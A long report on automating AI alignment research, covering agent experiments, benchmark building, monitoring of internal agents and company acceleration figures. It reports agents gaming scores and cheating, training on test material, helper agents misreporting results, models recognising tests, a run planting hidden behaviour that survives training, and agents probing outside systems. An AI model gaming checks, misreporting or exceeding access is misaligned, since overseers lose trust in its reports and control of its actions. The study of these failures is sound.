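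Chen and colleagues propose a standard division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. This would make people who can only implement and tune known methods less scarce, but people who can build trustworthy tests scarcer, because agents couldn't start work on a new failure until someone had built a test for it.

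Suitable failures may also run out. Some have no benchmark because they are new or very rare, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. The experiment also excludes research without a clear score, partly on purpose, because fixing a benchmark in advance makes the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear less likely.

The length of each trial also limits this research. An agent could try so many ideas because each took only about an hour to train and test. At that rate, five agents can run 150 trials in 30 hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for two days, the same 150 trials would take them 60 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment progress could then fall behind capability progress, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which ideas will work, so that agents use the long trials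 to test the most promising ones.

The researchers also did not test how long the improvements last. Developers often train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success at tasks such as coding. A model that had learned not to deceive users might lose that habit during this further training.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

All these experiments used a strong agent to improve much weaker models. AI companies would instead want the models they already trust to help align the next, more capable generation. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly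 worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

There are good reasons to doubt that an agent could replace most of a company's alignment training in two and a half days, which would be the paper's most important result if true. The agent was working directly to raise its score on a Petri audit, and the 65% is its score on that same audit. It is also the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's production training has to deal with many kinds of behaviour outside the ten failures, and a comparison on those ten doesn't measure how well it handles the rest. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does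 not directly apply to overall alignment.

For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Anthropic's claim that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The paper makes a more modest comparison with published training pipelines, which had broader aims. One used about 300,000 examples and another over 1.4 million, or about 125 and 580 times as many as the agent used.

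The two models were also close in capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on a general index. The trial shows that a model can produce useful training data for a slightly stronger one when a good automatic test is available. It provides little evidence about whether a model can supervise a much more capable successor, which was the problem behind the April experiment.

### Cheating, and evidence from outside Anthropic

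After each run of the August study, a monitoring model searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every case it flagged. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. None of the 39 was the method reported for any failure, and only one reached the top three in its ranking. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors can miss cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

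All three experiments came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and used Claude as the researcher. Anthropic would benefit if customers and regulators believed that alignment research could be automated. It has released the code for all three experiments so others can check the work, but no outside group seems to have published a replication of the April or August experiment.

The closest comparison is a set of runs by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The team built its own system, in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours, shared their findings and competed for the best score on a hidden test. Because the tasks were different from Anthropic's, these runs cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's numbers, but they are relevant to how far to trust a rising score.

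In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without harming its general coherence. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The records later showed that some had spent part of their time gaming the measure. The gaming did little damage, but an expert who knew the task well had missed it. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, in language that became harder to follow as the agents went on. It is therefore doubtful that people could refine the agents' methods as easily as Chen and colleagues hope, although the short papers required in the August study were meant to address this problem.

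The second run went best. Its task was to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that later training would not remove. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, which made the measure useless. They then designed harder tests, worked on those, and found a method that the team judged correct and useful. A second attempt with one fewer agent went much the same way, so the result was probably not a fluke. The team took it as a sign that agents can do better research when they are not trying to raise a score. It is also a small piece of evidence that agents can design a measure as well as improve their score on one. A3 had also written its own test questions, but in the April and August experiments the agents worked towards measures that people had chosen.

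## Case studies of open-ended research

Anthropic's agents always had a metric to improve. Much research has no such metric, because a team has to decide which version of a question is worth answering, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up on an approach. Experts can judge the result, but they need days to do it well and may disagree. Studies of open-ended research therefore cover a few projects rather than the dozens of tasks in a benchmark.

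Expert judgement usually means conference peer review, which is quite unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many cheap AI-written papers and report only those accepted. The company Sakana disclosed that it submitted three to a workshop in 2025 and that only one scored above the acceptance threshold, but other developers might not disclose their failures.

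### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made it public, and gave an agent the paper's central question. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent could not look up the answer, and the researchers had already spent months on the same problem.

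One paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is itself relevant to AI safety. It examines whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. A persona can affect how readily a model cheats on a task. The other paper, from the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a distinctive feature of this type of model.

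The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each had six days, $3,000 for the language model, a separate budget for graphics processors, and web access. They could start helper agents and request criticism from three outside reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper.

People stepped in to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft. The agents did everything else, including reading the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised most of the 12 collaborators who had made predictions, nine of whom had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

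### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The TabPFN agent discarded all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model does not improve an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts, although Nguyen's experience confirmed that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent also offered an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real data (guessing scores 0.5).

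The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration. It settled on a method after five hours, when its first attempt gave some positive results, and never tried the other two methods on its list. It picked five traits by hand, such as formality and cheerfulness, and measured them mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, pointed out that the measure could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything deeper about it has changed. Africa did find it interesting that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving very misaligned answers.

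The agents had received much of this criticism before they finished. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its final reviews named many of the faults the human experts later found. But it mixed the serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, though each had spent less than half of its language-model budget. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

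Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or faked results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The agents usually began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Their work was weak, but they reported it honestly, so the problem differs from the gaming that Anthropic saw.

To check whether the agent program was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It too reported a negative result and, in the team's judgment, contributed nothing new. The study gives no grade from the original authors for this run.

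### What two cases can support

If an agent has a probability *p* of writing an acceptable paper on a question like these, it fails twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)². The collaborators' median forecast for *p* was 30%, which gives a 49% chance of two failures. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence of the success rate. It is more informative that both papers fell far short of the standard and that the agents made similar mistakes on unrelated topics.

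The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. In an aside marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. He has argued publicly that research taste will become more valuable, and the core members of the Kirgis team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this and have released the reviews so that others can check them. Many of the faults, such as the hand-picked traits, do not depend on anyone's outlook.

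A bigger gap is that nobody gave the same six days and $3,000 to a human researcher who was new to the question. The original teams had worked for months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left money unspent, and that the reviewers objected more to the agents' choices than to the amount of work. I expect many people would also do badly in six days, though probably not by abandoning their best ideas on the first day.

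 The agents also had no option of reporting that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative-result papers.

### People and agents building a test together

In Anthropic's experiments, agents raised their scores on measures that people had built. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, tested how well an agent could build such a measure. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to create a benchmark of ten research tasks and improve it over ten rounds. In each round, Muse Spark and a weaker model attempted the tasks. An AI judge also checked whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful, because impossible tasks produce low scores just as hard ones do. The agent based each new version on the hardest earlier version that had passed these checks.

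The researchers varied how much direction a person gave the agent. When given none, the agent chose its own topic and produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building it, scored 98 out of 100. A benchmark with scores that high can hardly distinguish between strong models. For two other benchmarks, a person gave the agent either one sentence about what to measure or a detailed specification with selected sources.

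| Benchmark topic | Opus 5's score, one-sentence direction | Opus 5's score, detailed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

Human advice also helped when the agent got stuck. A third benchmark, about software bugs that quietly make a trained model worse, was still too easy after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to set tasks lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark's score on the best version in that branch fell to 64, compared with 88 in the branch without advice.

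In Anthropic's August study, by contrast, detailed human ideas made little difference. Those agents could find out within an hour whether an idea worked. A score helps an agent much less when it is building a test, so a person's knowledge of the subject may matter more. Naming a topic alone did little for the first benchmark in the table. The useful contribution was knowing which material to use and how to turn it into a good task, which is narrower than what people usually mean by research taste.

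These results come from very few runs, with ten tasks per benchmark. The detailed specification came with selected sources, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the instructions from that of the sources. Muse Spark built the tests, attempted them and judged their quality, so it might have overlooked its own mistakes. A harder test is also not necessarily more meaningful. Li and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth making difficult.

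The same study tested whether models can find cheating in the records of AI research runs. It used 169 records, most of them from honest runs to which the researchers had added cheating. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of them dishonest. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of the dishonest commands on average, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were innocent. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a model might do better at deciding which runs a person should inspect. But every record contained cheating, so the test did not measure how often a model would wrongly flag an honest run.

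### Between a score and an open question

Some benchmarks leave the method open but still score the result automatically. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a target test, ten hours on one graphics processor, and a small language model that has had only its initial training. The agent must find its own data and choose how to train the model. In the March results, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the models it started with and 51.1% for the versions their developers had released.

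The agents sometimes beat the developers on a single skill. One trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, the agent trained the model only for that skill, while Google had trained its version for many purposes. The agents also used conventional methods. They all relied mainly on training the model on example answers, and spent their effort on data and settings.

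Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going beyond 50% would probably take more advanced methods. The March scores are out of date, and scores had been rising fast, from 9.9% to 23.2% in roughly six months. The best agent also broke the rules most often, 12 times in 84 runs, mainly by training on test material.

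In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) came closer to open research. They took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept its data, scoring program and the older methods it had improved on. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. Running on GPT-5, it succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run beat the original paper on one of the task's two main scores but fell short of the older methods on the other.

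The agents' ideas were very similar. In more than 20 runs on the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, every method followed the same basic recipe under a different name. To test whether poor ideas were the main obstacle, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. The agent still failed to beat the older methods, which suggested that carrying out an idea was the bigger obstacle. These scores are for models from 2025, and the hint experiment used very few runs.

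Both benchmarks show clearly whether a method worked, but people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress. An agent could get a perfect score on either without considering whether the problem was worth solving.

### A benchmark for safety research

In November, frmsaul proposed combining scored safety tasks into one large benchmark, provisionally called AISafetyResearchBench. Candidate tasks include finding a hidden flaw in a model, making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and training small models to behave better. frmsaul argues that people can delegate such tasks even to an AI they do not trust, because anyone can check the score. Researchers would then have more time to work out how AI systems might cause harm, design new measures and interpret surprising results.

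No broad benchmark for AI safety research exists yet. frmsaul points to smaller benchmarks for particular skills, such as AuditBench for finding hidden behaviour in models, and to two small companies that specialise in safety-research tasks. Researchers could use a broad benchmark to choose a model for each job, and AI companies could compete over its public ranking. It might also reveal a model that deliberately does poor safety work, but only if someone compares the model's scores with its scores on similar tasks outside safety.

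The proposal leaves hard-to-score work to people. Its case for delegating the rest to untrusted AI depends on scores that an agent cannot fake. The violations in *PostTrainBench* and the missed cheating in the Meta study suggest that someone would have to check how an agent got its score. The benchmark would also need many good tasks, and the Meta results suggest that agents still need detailed human help to write them.

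### Which failures are likely to last

| Part of the work | What agents managed | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and ideas | Sensible first hypotheses, close to those of the original authors | Few new ideas once the first ones had failed |
| Running experiments | All the engineering in the two NeurIPS cases | Poor use of time and money |
| Judging significance | AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections | Agents gave serious and minor objections similar weight |
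| Noticing invalid results | Caught false reports from helper agents and leaked answers in test materials | Drew broad conclusions from a few weak experiments |
| Building tests | Completed the whole process alone | Made tests too easy without detailed human direction |

Models already have less trouble with engineering. GPT-5 struggled to carry out good ideas in *ResearchGym*, while the later models in the NeurIPS cases had little difficulty with the practical work. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Budgeting may also improve, because developers can easily measure it and train for it. Better instructions have not been enough so far. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the agent's instructions after some trial runs, but its changes did not solve the main problems.

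Judgement about significance is harder to train because it needs a reliable signal. AI reviewers might provide one, since they kept rejecting papers that the experts also rejected, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Developers could fairly easily test whether the reviewers can distinguish good human papers from poor AI-written ones by giving them a mix of both. If they can, agents could improve quickly at recognising weak work, and might learn to start again instead of adding caveats.

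Choosing questions will probably remain difficult for longer. It may take a field years to learn whether a question was worth asking, so developers have few clear examples to train on. Until AI reviewers prove reliable, people also have to judge what the agents produce, and few people know a given question well enough to do this. If a careful review takes two days and an agent finishes a paper every six days, three agents would keep one expert reviewing every day of the week.

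## Company records and outside audits: whether safety work keeps pace with capability

AI companies use the same agents for safety research as for making their models more capable. Judging whether safety work keeps pace requires measuring how much AI speeds up safety and capability teams in the same way, and comparing their staff and computing power. A safety team that works twice as fast still falls behind if the capability team also works twice as fast and doubles its staff.

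No company appears to publish a comparison of its progress in safety and in capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) said it was unclear whether AI raised productivity as much in safety teams as in others. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Companies have since released much more, but nearly all of it concerns capability or research as a whole.

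### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues also ask whether people can keep checking AI research as agents do more of it. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the checking the research needs and the checking it gets. In an invented example, a company's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a week, and 200 of them need a careful human check. The staff have time to check 150 but, with a deadline coming, check only 90, which leaves a gap of 110. More reviewers would cover the 50 that the staff don't have time for, but the other 60 go unchecked even though the staff have time for them.

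Automation could narrow the gap between safety work and capability work. Agents leave detailed records of what they did, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. Agents that write routine code also give researchers more time to review work. But a company may use that time for capability work instead, and agents produce far more work that needs checking. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors in it. If a company then employs fewer researchers, it also has fewer people to check the agents' work.

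They suspect that safety is harder to speed up than capability because progress is harder to measure, especially if models learn to hide their misbehaviour. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its IPO prospectus, saying that models' awareness of being tested puts "a significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess their safety (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

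### Ways to compare the two kinds of team

The simplest method is to test models on safety and capability tasks and compare how quickly they improve on each. However, most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover safety research. The existing tests also share the usual weaknesses of clear goals, short projects and leaked answers.

Good models also reach the top score quickly. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If models reach top scores on both safety and capability tasks, nobody can tell from the scores which kind of research is still speeding up.

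A company can also, with little effort, ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI. Comparing teams' answers may be more reliable than taking each answer at face value. If everyone overstates the benefit twofold, a safety team that reports working four times as fast and a capability team that reports six times have true speed-ups of two and three, so the ratio is still right. But the two teams may not exaggerate equally. Chan and colleagues point out that people may stop counting a task once AI does it, and that standard questions miss new tasks such as reading agents' logs. Safety teams may have more of these new tasks than capability teams do.

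Such surveys have been poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, the median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR also had doubts about the size of that effect.

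In randomised comparisons, researchers give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, then measure what they produce rather than what people believe. These trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and they are hard to compare from year to year because the participants differ. The choice of tasks can also decide the outcome, since long, ambiguous problems favour people working with AI, while well-defined ones favour AI alone. In safety research, somebody still has to score the results, so a trial does not avoid the measurement problem that may be slowing safety work.

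Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures in all. Several of the others would help to track staff and oversight:

| Measure | What a company could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Whether people now review AI work instead of doing research | Time is a poor guide to quality, and the software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Number of researchers in each team | Whether enough people remain to check the agents | Funding and the job market also change hiring |
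| Defects in AI-written work, by how closely people checked it | How large the oversight gap is | Nobody can count the errors that everyone missed |
| Trials in which an agent has orders to sabotage research | Whether the company's monitoring would catch it | An agent under orders may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted |
| Incidents in which agents subverted real research | Whether agents need more checking than before | Agents may escape detection, and some incidents are misunderstandings |
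| AI's part in major decisions | How much depends on an agent being right | Staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations |

Headcount is especially easy to misread because a company might hire more safety researchers even as agents take over most of what safety researchers used to do. Until the last parts of a job are automated, people can become more valuable by each directing more AI labour.

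### What the companies have published

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is one level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In over 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work.

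Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic derived the figure from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

The 26% is a share of work, so it does not measure how much faster the work goes. If that share needed no human time, and nothing else changed, researchers would get 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much done. Time spent supervising the AI reduces that gain, and AI's help with the rest of the work increases it. The figure also combines safety and capability research, so it does not show which is speeding up more.

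Computing power is the only resource that Anthropic has split between safety and capability work. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI carried out. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic put anything that helped both equally under capability.

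The second percentage implies that AI-run research used about twice as large a share of safety's computing power as of capability's, whatever the total used for AI-run research. For example, if AI-run research used 20% of all R&D computing power, it used 40% of safety's and about 19% of capability's. This may mean that safety teams have handed over more of their work to agents. It could equally mean that capability teams spend most of their computing power on large training experiments that people start. Some safety research also needs experts more than computers, so 6% is an imperfect measure of effort.

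In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system checks the agents' records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for another automatic review, and around 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records per thousand, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million.

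That is very little human checking, though it may be enough if the automatic monitors work well. Anthropic's totals don't show whether they do, because they count only what the monitors caught. To make the oversight gap possible to estimate, Anthropic would also have to publish how often the monitors miss something. It could measure this by, for example, planting bad behaviour or having people read a random sample of records.

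OpenAI has published less about how it divides its effort. In September it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. OpenAI has not given a separate figure for how much AI speeds up alignment work.

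In November, OpenAI also published its models' perplexity over time and suggested that companies use this metric to pace their development, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It measures capability, and no equally simple number exists for safety.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of capability research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though it had free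 use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times that rate.

The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

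METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, research without AI would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. People still directed most of that work, with AI assisting them.

Anthropic had the right to remove private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable concern, but without that evidence outsiders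 have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure, which is the number they would most want to check.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two doubts METR had about the result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement on other tasks, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is different from a company's progress.

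The assessment covers only capability. It gives no comparable figure for how fast Anthropic is improving at, for instance, finding hidden misbehaviour or making its models harder to steal. METR's main estimate would be the same whether safety research had also doubled its pace or had stood still.

### The threshold in the prospectus

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company would reach if AI let it make two years of capability progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

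In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

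In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model). Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in that card. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, gave a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

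Early in November, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, another of the company's system cards had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the company's direction. Based on her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already met the threshold.

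Neither version of the statement measures whether the safeguards are ready, though acting on a forecast is sensible if they take months to build. In the first amendment, Anthropic warned only that its models could advance faster than it can develop, test and introduce the safety and security measures they need, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice when the pace increased.

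Companies list many possible dangers in a prospectus to keep investors from later claiming ignorance, so a warning there that safety work may fall behind is weak evidence that it already has. Wang and Soni found that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its prospectus and called the returns on that spending unclear.

### Moving staff and delaying models

Companies have also moved staff and changed their schedules, which disrupts their business more than issuing a warning does. In August 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, after its agents had broken into or probed outside systems. These decisions suggest that neither company believed its safeguards were keeping up.

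The reassignment was large for a field with only about 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount, though much of the work was probably engineering rather than research. The move suggests that good general engineers can supply some of the missing safety labour, which is also the kind that agents can most easily add to. Because the engineers came from product teams, their reassignment may not have slowed capability research.

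On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that this means much, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or can tell when the safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. But the article accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements to investors carry legal risks.

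Anthropic also has a strong motive not to wait long. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in June the company had said the world should have the option of slowing AI development so that alignment research could keep up.

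Amodei also announced a rule that could directly change the balance between capability and safety research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for capability research, but its alignment, safety and security teams may use it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. If the rule had applied to all three, safety teams would have had sole use of the newest model about a third of the time. Capability teams would still have had the previous model, so the advantage depends on how much better each new model is. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety.

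Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI said in November that it was devoting "a significant amount of our frontier compute" to finding and patching flaws in open-source programs. It is unclear how much compute that is, or how much of it will go to patching, where maintainers most need help.

### How strong the feedback loop is

The case for urgency depends on a feedback loop in which better AI models speed up the research that produces still better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of whether this loop could sustain itself.

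Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster, the extra research leads to a further 5% gain, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain levels off at 20%. If each gain is instead at least as large as the one before, research keeps accelerating until something else limits it, such as a shortage of computing power or good new ideas. A doubling of pace over one year could be either the sum of shrinking gains or the start of growing ones.

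The doubling might also have less to do with the loop than METR thinks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Companies can therefore nearly double their pace by finding a better training method, and METR believes causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Mowshowitz concedes that the scores of released models, taken alone, could reflect a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate.

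Sceptics have recently underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic once argued that its staff's gains from AI, which it put at about fourfold, would have to be roughly ten times larger to double its overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. By October, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain, which is probably too high, and METR estimated that the overall pace had doubled. If AI caused most of that doubling, Anthropic had greatly overestimated the gain needed.

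METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Safety teams would also benefit from a strong loop, since they use the same models. But they also have to test each new model, and have less time to do it.

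## Economic reasoning: what automation does to the scarcity of human talent

Agents are the obvious source of extra labour for safety teams that are short of time, and they could relieve the shortage of human talent by replacing people. For that to happen, agents must be able to do the work, be cheap and numerous, and need little human attention. The amount of work must also grow more slowly than the supply of agents.

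Agents can already run scored experiments and find many kinds of software flaws, but they still do poorly at open-ended research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that agents would increase each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and Anthropic was already running about 30,000 agents at once in August.

A low hourly cost for AI models does not guarantee cheap results, because that also depends on what they produce. The Decoder describes a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each one percent of extra speed. METR gave six AI models the same task, with up to $10,000 to spend, but they made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the models started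 from a record that people had already heavily optimised.

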